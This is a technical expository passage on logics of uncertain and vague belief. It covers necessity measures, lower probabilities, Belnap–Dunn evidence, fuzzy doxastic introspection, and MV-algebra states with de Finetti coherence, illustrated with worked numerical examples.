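Berta's three sets are nested, since {rain} is part of {rain, snow}, which is part of {rain, snow, dry}. Her belief in "φ and ψ" is therefore the smaller of her beliefs in φ and in ψ. For example, she believes "rain or snow" to degree 0.8 and "rain or dry" to degree 0.5. Both are true only if it's raining, which she believes to degree 0.5. This is because if φ is true throughout one of the nested sets, it is also true throughout the smaller ones. So, of any two propositions, one is true throughout every set in which the other is.

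A measure with this property that gives 1 to "true" and 0 to "false" is a *necessity measure*. It belongs to possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, introduced in 1978. Its counterpart is the *possibility* of φ, which is 1 minus the necessity of ¬φ. The possibility of "φ or ψ" is the larger of the possibilities of φ and ψ. In Berta's case the possibilities are the plausibilities in the table above. Rain has possibility 1, snow 0.5 and dry weather 0.2, so "snow or dry" has possibility 0.5.

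Hájek and colleagues gave a logic for necessity in 1995. They read the modal statement, written Nφ here, as "φ is certain". They kept the tautology and conditional axioms, and put two others in the place of negation and additivity:

- ¬N(false)
- (Nφ ∧ Nψ) ↔ N(φ ∧ ψ)

The weak conjunction of two claims of certainty thus has exactly the same degree as the certainty of their conjunction, whereas for probability it was only an upper limit. Exactly the necessity measures satisfy the axioms, and graded proofs reach the lowest necessity that the premises allow. Hájek and colleagues admit that possibility theory doesn't need all the machinery of their logic. They include it to show how to replace one measure of uncertainty with another.

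Necessity is truth-functional for "and" but not for "not", so its values aren't limited to 0 and 1. Berta's degree of belief is 0 for both snow and dry weather, but 0.5 for "no snow" and 0.8 for "not dry".

The practical difference from probability is greatest in long arguments. If φ and φ → ψ are certain to at least degrees r and s respectively, ψ is certain to at least the smaller of r and s. An argument with 100 premises, each certain to degree 0.99, therefore guarantees its conclusion to at least degree 0.99, while under Adams's rule the guarantee could drop to 0.

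A necessity measure can't represent the reasonable near-certainty that a given ticket in the 100-ticket lottery will lose. "All the tickets lose" is impossible, so its necessity is 0. That necessity equals the smallest of the necessities of "Ticket 1 loses", "Ticket 2 loses" and so on, so at least one of these claims has necessity 0. If the tickets are all alike, every one of these claims does. Necessity measures suit evidence that points in one direction with more or less precision, as Clara's call does, but not evidence that is divided between rival possibilities.

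### The lowest of several probabilities

A person may also have several probabilities and no way to choose among them. Suppose three forecasters predict the weather at the hut. Each rules out a different one of rain, snow and dry weather and gives each of the other two a probability of 0.5. Berta thinks that one forecaster is right but has no idea which. The *lower probability* of an event is the lowest probability that any forecaster gives it. It is 0 for each kind of weather, because one forecaster rules that kind out, and 0.5 for each pair, such as "rain or snow". The *upper probability* is the highest that any forecaster gives. It is 0.5 for each kind of weather and 1 for each pair.

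No mass function has these values as its beliefs. Since the belief in each single kind of weather is 0, each pair's 0.5 would have to be mass on the pair itself, so the three pairs would have a total mass of 1.5, but masses must sum to 1. The lower probabilities satisfy the inequality for two events, so this case also shows why belief functions need the inequalities for more events. Conversely, every belief function is a lower probability. It gives each event the lowest probability the event can have when each set's mass is divided among its members.

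Putting the same two modalities in the opposite order expresses lower probabilities. P□φ is the belief in φ, the probability that the evidence establishes φ. The truth degree of □Pφ is the lowest degree that Pφ has in any world the information leaves open. If each forecaster's distribution belongs to its own world, □Pr has degree 0 and □P(r ∨ s) has degree 0.5. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár likewise read a box before a probability claim as the lower probability in the accessible states.

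*A Modal Logic for Uncertainty* (Corsi, Flaminio and colleagues, 2023) allows both orders of P and □ in one language, which has Łukasiewicz connectives and an S5 box that also applies to formulas with truth degrees. The part of the language for lower probabilities consists of formulas that combine claims of the form □Pφ, such as □Pr → □Ps. Corsi and colleagues prove that one set of axioms is complete for both belief functions and lower probabilities when the language is restricted to the part that suits each. The position of the box determines which theory a formula is about.

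### Evidence that contradicts itself

In all these theories, φ and ¬φ exclude each other, so the evidence may fail to decide between them but can't support both at once. Real informants contradict each other, and sometimes themselves. In the 1970s, J. Michael Dunn and Nuel Belnap devised a logic for such information, in which a source can describe a statement as true, false, both, or neither. "Not φ" is true if φ is false, and false if φ is true. "φ and ψ" is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one is false. "φ or ψ" is true if at least one part is true, and false if both are false.

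Suppose ten hikers talk about the road to the hut. Four say that it was closed and two say that it wasn't. One says first that it was closed and later that it wasn't, and three don't mention it. If every hiker counts equally, the support for and against each statement is as follows:

| Statement | Support for | Support against |
|---|---|---|
| The road was closed | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The road was not closed | 0.3 | 0.5 |
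| It was closed and not closed | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| It was closed or not closed | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Support for a statement and support against it need not add up to 1. Silent hikers lower the sum, and hikers who contradict themselves raise it above 1 if they outnumber the silent ones. The law for "or" still holds, since 0.7 = 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1.

Bílková and colleagues add Łukasiewicz logic as an outer layer to this in two ways. In one logic, the statement that φ is probable has a pair of values, (0.5, 0.3) for the closed road. This logic has one negation that subtracts each value from 1 and another that swaps the two values. With the swapping negation, "not φ" is again probable exactly to the degree that φ isn't probable, because both sides have the values (0.3, 0.5). The other logic has four modalities, for pure belief, pure disbelief, conflict and uncertainty. Their degrees, which are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1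 and 0.3 for the closed road, always add up to 1, so ordinary Łukasiewicz logic with Δ is enough. Formulas of either logic can be translated into the other. Deciding whether a formula is valid is coNP-complete in both, as it is in Łukasiewicz logic itself.

Bílková and colleagues interpret the numbers as a person's certainty, which the person infers from what the sources say, but "support" seems a better word. Someone who has listened to the ten hikers believes that one of them was confused, rather than believing to degree 0.1 that the road was both closed and not closed. Classical probability can also represent these numbers, because Bílková and colleagues show that one can replace each negated letter ¬p inside the events with a new letter p′ without affecting validity. "It was said that p" and "It was said that not p" are then separate events, and both or neither may occur.

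The approach is most useful when sources disagree strongly, as an example in *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* shows. A patient has exactly one of the diseases a, b and c. One doctor gives 0.9 to a, 0.1 to b and rules out c. The other gives 0.9 to c, 0.1 to b and rules out a. Dempster's rule for combining two mass functions multiplies the mass of each set in the first by the mass of each set in the second and assigns the product to the intersection of the two sets. It then discards the products of sets that don't overlap and scales up the rest to add up to 1. Here the doctors agree only on b, with a product of 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. The rule discards the other 0.99, and b ends up with a mass of 1.

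This is correct if both doctors are infallible, because between them they have ruled out a and c. But if they can make mistakes, the result is strange, since both thought b improbable. Replacing the two zeros with 0.0001 hardly helps, because b still gets 0.98.

Over Belnap–Dunn logic, nothing has to be discarded, because statements that contradict each other can still be combined. If each doctor's opinion includes the denial of the other two diseases, the combined evidence is:

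| Disease | Support for | Support against |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 1 |
| b | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| c | 0.9 | 1 |

We can't make a diagnosis from these numbers, but we can see that the doctors almost agree that the patient doesn't have b and disagree about a and c, which is a good reason to ask a third doctor. Dempster's rule itself multiplies masses, which Łukasiewicz connectives can't do. Godo and colleagues made a start on expressing the rule in a logic that has products, but Dubois and colleagues still describe adding it to their simpler logic as an open problem.

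## Can the logic express beliefs about beliefs?

Berta believes to degree 0.7 that it has rained. Clara may wonder how strongly Berta believes this, and Berta may be unsure herself. The logic of Hájek and colleagues cannot express either thought, because its grammar excludes P(Pr), "It is probable that rain is probable". It also excludes formulas that mix statements about events with statements about their probability, such as r → Pw, "If it has rained, wind is probable", and Pr → r, "If rain is probable, it has rained".

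### Why the grammar keeps the layers apart

P measures the set of worlds where an event occurs. Pr doesn't determine such a set, because it has degree 0.7 in all four worlds.

The formula Δ(0.7 → Pr), which means "Rain has a probability of at least 0.7", is two-valued and determines a set of worlds. But a model has only one probability measure, so the formula is true in all worlds or in none, and its probability can only be 1 or 0. Berta would always be certain of her exact degrees of belief. To represent doubts about a degree of belief, a model must let the degree vary from world to world.

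The mixture r → Pw is less of a problem. In a rainy world r has the value 1, so the formula's value is 1 → 0.6 = 0.6, and in a dry world its value is 1. The value therefore depends on which world is actual, whereas all the outer formulas so far have had the same value in every world. A logic with mixtures or nested beliefs has to evaluate every formula at a particular world, as possible-worlds models of knowledge do.

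### Belief when states are hard to tell apart

*Doxastic Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic* (Dastgheib and Farahani, 2023) drops the two layers. Propositional letters can have any truth degree, and the doxastic (belief) operator B, read "it is believed that", can be applied to any formula, including one that already contains B. This B is different from the one in the theory of evidence, which was short for P□.

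A model consists of states and a number R(s, s′) from 0 to 1 for each pair of them. R(s, s′) is the degree to which a person in state s is unable to tell s from s′. If it is 1, s′ is fully open to the person, and if it is 0, the person can rule s′ out. The value of Bφ in state s is the lowest value, over all states s′, of

max(1 − R(s, s′), value of φ in s′).

A state reduces the belief in φ only if φ is not fully true there and the person can't rule the state out. When all the numbers are 0 or 1, Bφ is true if and only if φ is true in every state the person can't rule out.

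Suppose Berta looks at a road through fog, and let p be the vague statement "The road is muddy". There are three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂. R is 0.6 from each state to itself and to the next one, and 0 otherwise. If p has the values 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, Berta's beliefs are these:

| State | p | Bp | BBp | Bp → BBp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| s₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| s₂ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

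In s₀, for example, Bp is the smallest of max(0.4, 0.8), max(0.4, 0.9) and max(1, 0.7), which is 0.8. The same calculation for BBp uses the column for Bp, where the 0.7 in s₁ lowers the result to 0.7. The formula Bp → BBp expresses *positive introspection*, the principle that people who believe something also believe that they believe it. This formula is true only to degree 0.9 in s₀.

*Negative introspection*, ¬Bp → B¬Bp, says that people who don't believe something believe that they don't believe it. It fails if p has the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7:

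| State | p | Bp | ¬Bp | B¬Bp | ¬Bp → B¬Bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| s₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| s₂ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |

Oddly, Berta partly rules out even the state she is in in this model. That is why she believes p to degree 0.4 in s₀, although p has only the value 0.2 there. But both introspection principles would still fail in s₀ if R were 1 from each state to itself.

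### Which conditions restore introspection

Dastgheib and Farahani find a condition on R that makes each principle wholly true. ⊥ again stands for something wholly false.

| Principle | Condition |
|---|---|
| ¬B⊥ (no belief in contradictions) | from every state, R is 1 to at least one state |
| Bφ → φ (beliefs are true) | R(s, s) = 1 for every state |
| Bφ → BBφ | R(s, s″) is at least the smaller of R(s, s′) and R(s′, s″) |
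| ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | R is never above 0.5 |

The condition for positive introspection is reasonable. Berta partly confuses s₀ with s₁ and s₁ with s₂ in the fog, so she should also partly confuse s₀ with s₂. If R(s₀, s₂) is 0.6 as well, Bp falls to 0.7 in s₀ and equals BBp.

Negative introspection holds if R is never above 0.5. In that case 1 − R is never below 0.5, so every statement of the form Bφ has a value of at least 0.5. Bφ and B¬Bφ then add up to at least 1, as the principle requires. But B⊥ also has a value of at least 0.5, so a person who meets this condition believes every contradiction to a degree of at least 0.5.

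The natural alternative is to divide the states into groups, as in S5, with R = 1 within a group and R = 0 between groups. Then Bφ has the same value throughout a group, and both introspection principles hold even if φ is vague. This doesn't work if the boundaries between groups are blurred. Suppose there are two states with R = 1 from each to itself and R = 0.6 between them, and φ is false in s and true in t. In s, Berta doesn't believe φ at all, so ¬Bφ is 1. In t, she believes φ to degree 0.4. Since she can't rule out t when she is in s, B¬Bφ is only 0.6 in s. Negative introspection therefore fails even though the model meets the other three conditions.

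The condition for avoiding contradictory beliefs is also easy to violate by accident. Dastgheib and Farahani adapt the puzzle of the muddy children, who can see the mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. In their version, muddiness and visual impairment come in degrees, and R is never higher than a child's degree of impairment, even from a state to itself. A child with perfect eyesight therefore has R = 0 everywhere and believes every statement to degree 1, including contradictions.

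### Why B is not a probability

For a two-valued φ, the value of Bφ at s is 1 minus the highest R(s, s′) among the states s′ where φ is false. If R(s, s′) = 1 for at least one s′, B is a necessity measure, with R(s, s′) as the possibility of s′. Like every necessity measure, it can't assign positive belief to both of two incompatible statements.

Suppose the only states are "heads" and "tails", and Berta wants to believe in heads to degree 0.7 and in tails to degree 0.3. Belief in heads gets 0.7 if R to "tails" is 0.3, and belief in tails gets 0.3 if R to "heads" is 0.7. But then R is below 1 for both states, so Berta also believes to degree 0.3 that the coin shows both heads and tails. If R to "heads" is 1, she doesn't believe in tails at all.

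Dastgheib and Farahani also define a *skeptical belief*. Its degree in the actual state s is the lowest of a set of numbers, one for each state s′. If the person can rule s′ out completely, the number is the value of φ in s′. Otherwise, it is 1 if φ is wholly true in s, and R(s, s′) times the value of φ in s if not. The degree of skeptical belief never exceeds the value of φ in s, so nobody can have a skeptical belief in a contradiction.

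Their motivating example comes from cryptography. An attacker tries to find out which of two messages someone encrypted using a random number. If the number has been used before, the attacker can work out that it was the second message. Let p be "It was the second message", with the value 1 in the state where the number is a repeat and 0.5 in the others. In the repeat state the attacker has no doubt about p, but ordinary belief in p has the value 0.5, while skeptical belief has the value 1.

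However, the 0.5 results from Dastgheib and Farahani's choice of R. In their model, the attacker in the state with the repeat can rule out that state but not the others. If we reverse this, as we should for someone who knows that the number is a repeat, ordinary belief also gets 1.

Skeptical belief also behaves strangely in simple cases. Suppose s and u are the only states, a person can't tell them apart at all, and p is true in s and false in u. The person's skeptical belief in p then has degree 1 in s, although p might be false for all the person can tell. Dastgheib and Farahani say that skeptical belief obeys both introspection principles if R is always 0 or 1, but positive introspection fails if we add a state t where p is true and which the person can tell apart from s and u. Skeptical belief in p still has degree 1 in s, but it has degree 0 in t, because p is false in u and the person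 in t can rule u out. The skeptical belief that one has this belief therefore has degree 0 in s.

### Logics that no list of axioms can capture

B obeys one important law for every choice of R, the distribution law B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ). Most many-valued modal logics use a slightly different operator, □. It replaces max(1 − R(s, s′), y), where y is the value of φ in s′, with the Łukasiewicz implication R(s, s′) → y, which is min(1, 1 − R(s, s′) + y). *On Łukasiewicz Topological Semantics* (Khan, Martins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two worlds, w and v, in which □ violates the distribution law. From w, R is 1 to w itself and 0.5 to v. Both p and q have the value 1 in w, and in v they have the values 0.5 and 0. At w, □(p → q) and □p therefore have the value 1, but □q has the value 0.5.

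| Formula | Value in v | With □, in w | With B, in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| p → q | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| p | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| q | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With □, the law has the value 1 → (1 → 0.5) = 0.5. Because v is only half open, □ adds 0.5 to each formula's value at v, up to a maximum of 1. This raises p → q and p from 0.5 to 1, but q only from 0 to 0.5. B only raises values below 0.5 to 0.5, so all three formulas get 0.5.

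If R is always 0 or 1, □ and B are the same, and the distribution law holds for both. Even then, a complete set of axioms is hard to find. Dastgheib and Farahani offer a completeness proof for their logic, but it constructs only models in which every value is 0 or 1. If the proof were correct, every classically valid formula would be provable, including p ∨ ¬p, which isn't valid when p can be partly true.

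The difficulty is general when truth degrees can be any number from 0 to 1. It concerns assumptions that hold in every world, such as the rules of a game that everybody knows, and everybody knows that everybody knows. Vidal (2022) proved in *Undecidability and Non-Axiomatizability of Modal Many-Valued Logics* that no computer program can decide what follows from finitely many such assumptions in modal Łukasiewicz logic, or even list all the correct inferences. The logic therefore has no complete set of axioms and rules that a computer can recognise, because a program could then list the correct inferences by going through all the proofs. The proof encodes Post's correspondence problem, an unsolvable puzzle about matching strings of letters, in the truth degrees at successive worlds. The same result holds for the modal logic based on the product t-norm.

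Vidal's result doesn't apply to the set of valid formulas, the ones that are wholly true in every world of every model. In *On the relation between modal and multi-modal logics over Łukasiewicz logic*, Esteva, Godo and Rodríguez show that a formula is valid for the infinitely many truth degrees from 0 to 1 exactly when it is valid for every finite scale of evenly spaced degrees that includes the truth constants in the formula. They use this to give a new proof that a computer can decide which formulas are valid.

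One can also avoid the problem by using a single finite scale, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. *On the relationship between fuzzy autoepistemic logic and fuzzy modal logics* (Blondeel, Flaminio and colleagues, 2015) does this for a belief operator B whose value is the lowest truth degree of φ in any accessible world. With a two-valued accessibility relation, the paper gives complete axioms for three logics of belief and knowledge that include both introspection principles. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete in these logics. The paper is about reasoning from one's own lack of belief, as in "If I don't believe that the shop has moved, it is where it was", and for this purpose nesting B matters more than adding up probabilities.

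### Probabilities inside a box

Another way to extend the logic is to keep P for two-valued events and put a modality in front of the belief claims, as in □Pφ, which we described earlier as the lowest of several probabilities. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár use □Pφ in a logic where every world has its own probability measure. They combine it with the connectives of ŁΠ½, so the logic can also express products.

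In their warehouse example, "light on" and "light off" are separate worlds. Let f be "The robot fetches the right item", and let Pf have the value 0.8 in the first world and 0.2 in the second. Suppose Clara doesn't know whether the light is on. The value of □φ is the lowest value that φ takes in the worlds Clara can't rule out, and the value of ◇φ, short for ¬□¬φ, is the highest.

| Formula | Meaning | Value |
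|---|---|---|
| □Pf | the lowest probability of success, for all Clara knows | 0.2 |
| ◇Pf | the highest | 0.8 |
| □Pf ↔ ◇Pf | how far Clara's information settles the probability | 0.4 |
| □Δ(0.2 → Pf) | Clara is certain that the probability is at least 0.2 | 1 |
| □Δ(0.7 → Pf) | Clara is certain that it is at least 0.7 | 0 |
| □(0.7 → Pf) | Clara is certain that it is not much below 0.7 | 0.5 |

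If Clara believed to degree 0.5 that the light is on, her degree of belief in success would be 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár don't assign her a degree of belief about the light because the story doesn't give one. They only record which worlds she can't rule out.

The logic still excludes mixtures, so it can't directly express "If the light is on, the robot will probably succeed". In this example, though, Pq → Pf can replace the mixture q → Pf, where q is "The light is on". The robot can't operate the switch, so if the light is on at the start, it is certain to be on at the end. Pq therefore has the value 1 in the world where the light is on at the start and 0 in the other, and Pq → Pf has the values 0.8 and 1, just as q → Pf would.

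Boxes can also stand for actions. If □ stands for pressing the light switch, the claim that pressing it doesn't lower the robot's chances much becomes Pf → □Pf, which has the value 0.4 if the light is on and 1 if it is off. If we put Clara's own box in front of the whole formula, the new formula has the value 0.4, because she can't rule out that the light is on. It expresses a belief about a changing probability, with one modality inside another.

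Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a formula follows from finitely many others, provided that only finitely many worlds are accessible from each world. This does not conflict with Vidal's result, because the premises here need to be wholly true only in the world where one evaluates the conclusion. The decision procedure looks for a counterexample by following one chain of worlds at a time and deleting each world after checking it. No chain is longer than the formulas' deepest nesting of boxes allows, so the procedure needs only a moderate amount of memory. In each world, it checks that the required values satisfy certain polynomial inequalities and that some probability could produce them.

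The problem can't be much easier, because it contains classical modal logic. Replacing each letter p of a classical modal formula with ΔPp makes all values 0 or 1, so the Łukasiewicz connectives behave classically.

### Probable knowledge

In the robot's logic, boxes can't occur inside P. In 2026 Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár lifted this restriction and gave every agent their own probability measure in each world. P_B stands for Berta's probability, P_C for Clara's, and K_B and K_C for "Berta knows that" and "Clara knows that". An event inside P can be a two-valued claim about what someone knows or about the result of an action.

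In one of their examples, Berta is bidding in an auction, and her next move depends on whether her rival Clara knows that the item is rare. If a is "The item is rare", then P_B(K_C a) is Berta's degree of belief that Clara knows this. This formula has the form P□φ, which was also used to express belief functions. With a box for the action of placing an aggressive bid, the logic can also express how probable Berta thinks it is that Clara will drop out after such a bid.

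K can still precede a belief claim. The value of K_C P_B a is the lowest degree of belief in a that Berta might have, for all Clara knows. Deciding whether a formula is valid remains PSPACE-complete when each world has access to only finitely many others, and for some restricted kinds of formulas it takes polynomial time.

Since the mid-2000s, Ana Casali, Lluís Godo and Carles Sierra have developed software agents that don't use nested beliefs. The agents follow the belief–desire–intention design, which keeps separate records of what an agent takes to be true, what it wants and what it has decided to do. Each attitude has its own two-layer logic with Łukasiewicz connectives on the outside. The degree of a belief claim is a probability, while the degree of a desire claim measures how welcome an outcome would be. Rules connecting the logics determine the degree of an intention. A travel assistant,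 for example, will have a strong intention to book a trip if the customer very much wants a beach, the trip will very probably lead to one, and it doesn't cost too much. This is enough for choosing a plan, but such an agent can't represent doubts about its own beliefs or guesses about the customer's beliefs.

Some simple beliefs about beliefs can't be expressed in any of these probability logics. Suppose Clara knows that it rained, and she believes to degree 0.4 that Berta has read the station's records and is now certain that it rained. If Berta hasn't read them, she still believes to degree 0.7 that it rained. Clara should then believe to degree 0.4 that Berta's degree of belief is at least 0.9. The formula for this would be P_C(Δ(0.9 → P_B r)), but the grammar doesn't allow P inside P, even behind a Δ.

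The mathematics allows this formula. Δ(0.9 → P_B r) is two-valued and is true in some worlds and false in others, so Clara's measure only needs to be defined on the set of worlds where it is true. In 1994, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern defined probabilities of such events for a two-valued logic. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár chose simpler models because they assign probabilities only to classical combinations of events in their 2025 work, and only to claims about knowledge and actions in their 2026 work. So far, the many-valued approach has achieved less here than the two-valued one.

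P_C(P_B r), without the Δ, is a harder case. P_B r has the value 1 in some worlds and 0.7 in others, so Clara would need a degree of belief in a statement that may be only partly true.

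## How strongly should one believe a vague proposition?

Berta has never met Emil. She knows only that he is 185, 175 or 165 cm tall, and she gives these heights the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On the scale where "Anton is tall" is true to degree 0.7, "Emil is tall" is true to degree 1 if he is 185 cm, 0.5 if he is 175 cm and 0 if he is 165 cm. Berta is uncertain about Emil's height, as she was about the covered coin, but measuring him would not make "tall" any less vague. How strongly should she believe that Emil is tall?

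### Belief as expected truth value

The philosopher Nicholas Smith answers that a degree of belief is an expected truth value. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, sets out his formula. One multiplies the truth degree of the proposition in each possible world by the probability one gives that world, and adds up the results. For Berta this is

0.5 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.65.

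The sum is an ordinary probability when nothing is vague, because every truth degree is then 0 or 1. If nothing is uncertain, one world has all the weight, so the degree of belief equals the truth degree in that world. For example, everybody in the room knows Anton's height, so they should all believe to degree 0.7 that he is tall.

For a compound, one works out the truth degree in each world first and averages afterwards. Suppose that Clara has measured Emil at 178 cm, and that Dora thinks he is 185 cm with probability 0.65 and 165 cm with probability 0.35. All three women believe "Emil is tall" to the same degree, but their beliefs in compounds differ:

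| | Emil is tall | tall ∧ not tall | tall ∨ not tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berta (uncertain and vague) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Clara (only vague) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Dora (only uncertain) | 0.65 | 0 | 1 |

Dora's beliefs follow the laws of probability, and Clara's follow Łukasiewicz's truth tables. Berta's do neither, although her 0.15 and 0.85 still add up to 1. The truth functions apply only inside each world, and no truth function could produce this table, since the same input of 0.65 leads to three different outputs.

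(By the same rule, Clara would believe "Berta finds rain probable" to degree 0.82 if she gives 0.4 to Berta's being certain of rain and 0.6 to Berta's believing in it to degree 0.7.)

### Every state is an average of truth degrees

Lotfi Zadeh had proposed the same sum in 1968 as the probability of a *fuzzy event*, an event that can occur to some degree. *A logic for reasoning about the probability of fuzzy events* (Flaminio and Godo, 2007) gives the example of chaotic traffic in Rome tomorrow. Traffic can be more or less chaotic, so the probability is its average degree of chaos over the ways the day might go.

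Zadeh's sum starts from a list of worlds and their probabilities. In 1995 Daniele Mundici found laws for such averages that don't mention worlds, just as the additivity law for ordinary probability doesn't. He stated them for *MV-algebras*, which are to Łukasiewicz logic what Boolean algebras are to classical logic. An MV-algebra is a set with an element 0 and operations ⊕ and ¬ such that ⊕ is commutative and associative, x ⊕ 0 = x, ¬¬x = x, x ⊕ ¬0 = ¬0, and

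¬(¬x ⊕ y) ⊕ y = ¬(¬y ⊕ x) ⊕ x.

The two sides of this equation are the weak disjunctions x ∨ y and y ∨ x. The interval [0,1] with the Łukasiewicz operations is an MV-algebra, and so is the set of all functions from worlds to truth degrees.

A *state* on an MV-algebra is a function s from its elements to [0,1] with two properties:

- s(1) = 1, where 1 is short for ¬0.
- If x ⊙ y = 0, then s(x ⊕ y) = s(x) + s(y).

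The condition x ⊙ y = 0 replaces the requirement that x and y exclude each other. For functions on worlds, it means that the truth degrees of x and y never add up to more than 1 in any world, so x ⊕ y is their ordinary sum. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, every expected truth value is a state. On two-valued events, a state is a finitely additive probability. Since x ⊙ ¬x = 0 and x ⊕ ¬x = 1, every state gives x and ¬x values that add up to 1.

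The converse is less obvious. Could some function obey Mundici's two laws without being an average of truth degrees? Let t be "Emil is tall", and suppose for now that t can only have the degrees 1, ½ and 0. Four compounds of t then have these values:

| Formula | t = 1 | t = ½ | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t ⊙ t | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| t ∧ ¬t | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| (t ∧ ¬t) ⊕ (t ∧ ¬t) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ¬t ⊙ ¬t | 0 | 0 | 1 |

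The first, third and fourth formulas are two-valued and stand for "wholly tall", "half tall" and "not tall at all". Exactly one of them is true in any world, so every state gives them probabilities that add up to 1. The first two rows add up to the values of t, and these sums never exceed 1, so s(t) = s(t ⊙ t) + s(t ∧ ¬t). The third row is twice the second, so s(t ∧ ¬t) is half the probability of "half tall". Therefore s(t) is the probability of "wholly tall" plus half the probability of "half tall", which is Smith's formula.

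The same argument works for any finite scale, because for each degree some formula has the value 1 at that degree and 0 at all others. It fails when every number from 0 to 1 is a truth degree, because formulas then define continuous functions, which can't have this property. Tomáš Kroupa and Giovanni Panti proved independently in the 2000s that the result still holds, with an integral in place of the sum. For every state there is exactly one probability measure on the evaluations such that the state's value at each element is that element's average truth degree.

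### Bets that pay in part

De Finetti's justification for probability also carries over. Suppose a bookmaker sets a price for a bet on each of several propositions, and a gambler may buy or sell bets at these prices. A bet pays as many euros as the proposition's truth degree, so if "Anton is tall" is true to degree 0.70, a bet on it pays 0.70 euros. In Giles's game, by contrast, each trial succeeds or fails, and the speaker pays a whole euro or nothing. The prices are *coherent* if no combination of bets guarantees the bookmaker a loss whatever the truth degrees are. By Mundici's theorem, prices are coherent exactly when some state assigns them to the propositions (see Flaminio and Ugolini 2023, *Encoding de Finetti's Coherence within Łukasiewicz Logic and MV-Algebras*).

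Let x be "Emil is tall" and y be "Fritz is tall". Suppose a bookmaker who knows neither man's height prices a bet on x ∨ y at 0.40 and a bet on x ⊕ y at 0.90. A gambler sells one bet on x ⊕ y and buys two on x ∨ y, which leaves her with 0.10. She must then pay out x + y or 1, whichever is smaller. Her own two bets pay her twice the larger of x and y, which is at least x + y. She therefore gains at least 0.10 whatever the men's heights are.

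We can draw the coherent prices for these two bets as points in a square. Each pair of truth degrees for x and y gives the point (x ∨ y, x ⊕ y), and the averages of these points fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (½, 1). If the price point lies in the triangle, some probabilities make every combination of bets break even on average, so no combination can win for certain. If it lies outside, like (0.4, 0.9), a straight line separates it from the triangle, and the line's coefficients give the number of each bet to buy or sell for a certain win.

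Vagueness allows prices that would guarantee a loss on a two-valued event. For a bet on "the coin shows heads or it doesn't", any price except one euro guarantees the bookmaker a loss, because the gambler can buy the bet if the price is lower and sell it if it is higher. For "Emil is tall ∨ Emil is not tall", every price from 0.50 to 1 euro is coherent.

### A logic for vague events

Flaminio and Godo extended the two-layer logic of Hájek and colleagues to such events in 2007. In the logic they called FP(Ł,Ł), the first Ł names the logic of the events and the second the logic of the belief claims. Łukasiewicz connectives now appear on both sides of P. The conditional and negation axioms look the same as before, a rule allows one to infer Pφ from φ, and the additivity axiom uses the strong connectives inside P:

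P(φ ⊕ ψ) ↔ [(Pφ → P(φ ⊙ ψ)) → Pψ].

For two-valued events, ⊕ and ⊙ are the ordinary "or" and "and", so this axiom is the same as the old one. For vague events, it gives the right answer even if φ and ψ are the same. For Berta, the value of Pt is 0.65 and that of P(t ⊙ t) is 0.5, since t ⊙ t is true only at 185 cm. The right-hand side is (0.65 → 0.5) → 0.65 = 0.85 → 0.65 = 0.8. This equals her average for t ⊕ t, which is wholly true at both 185 and 175 cm.

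Flaminio and Godo could prove completeness only for events with a finite scale of truth degrees. With a finite scale, finitely many letters give only finitely many events up to equivalence, as in classical logic, so finitely many axioms are enough. When truth degrees can be any number from 0 to 1, a single letter gives infinitely many events, such as t, t ⊕ t and t ⊕ t ⊕ t. The proof would then need infinitely many axioms as premises, and it fails because Łukasiewicz logic is complete only for finitely many premises. A later proof used *hyperstates*, whose values may differ by infinitely small amounts. If a formula isn't provable, some hyperstate makes it less than wholly true. The formula mentions only finitely many events, so one can replace their values under the hyperstate with ordinary numbers that add up in the same way. FP(Ł,Ł) is therefore complete for ordinary states, and Flaminio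 and Ugolini extended this from theorems to inferences from a premise.

They also found a way to do without P for any particular inference. For Emil and Fritz, write a for P(x ∨ y) and b for P(x ⊕ y). The formula

(a → b) ∧ (b → (a ⊕ a))

is wholly true exactly when b is at least a and at most 2a, which describes the triangle of coherent prices. Anything that FP(Ł,Ł) can prove from a premise about these two events, plain Łukasiewicz logic can prove from the translated premise together with this formula. For any finite list of events, the coherent prices form a shape with flat sides and rational corners, and by McNaughton's theorem some formula describes it. A computer can find this formula, so it can decide which inferences are correct in FP(Ł,Ł). But one needs a new formula for every list of events, because no single one contains the whole theory of states.

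Conditional probability is less settled. A natural definition is the state of "φ and ψ" divided by the state of ψ, but the result depends on which "and" is used. Suppose that φ and ψ are both certain to be half true. With ⊙, "φ given ψ" and "¬φ given ψ" both get 0, but they should add up to 1. With the product, which Kroupa proposed, each gets 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Flaminio and Godo treat conditional states as a basic notion with its own axioms, which avoids adding a product to the logic of events.

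### When the evidence is imprecise too

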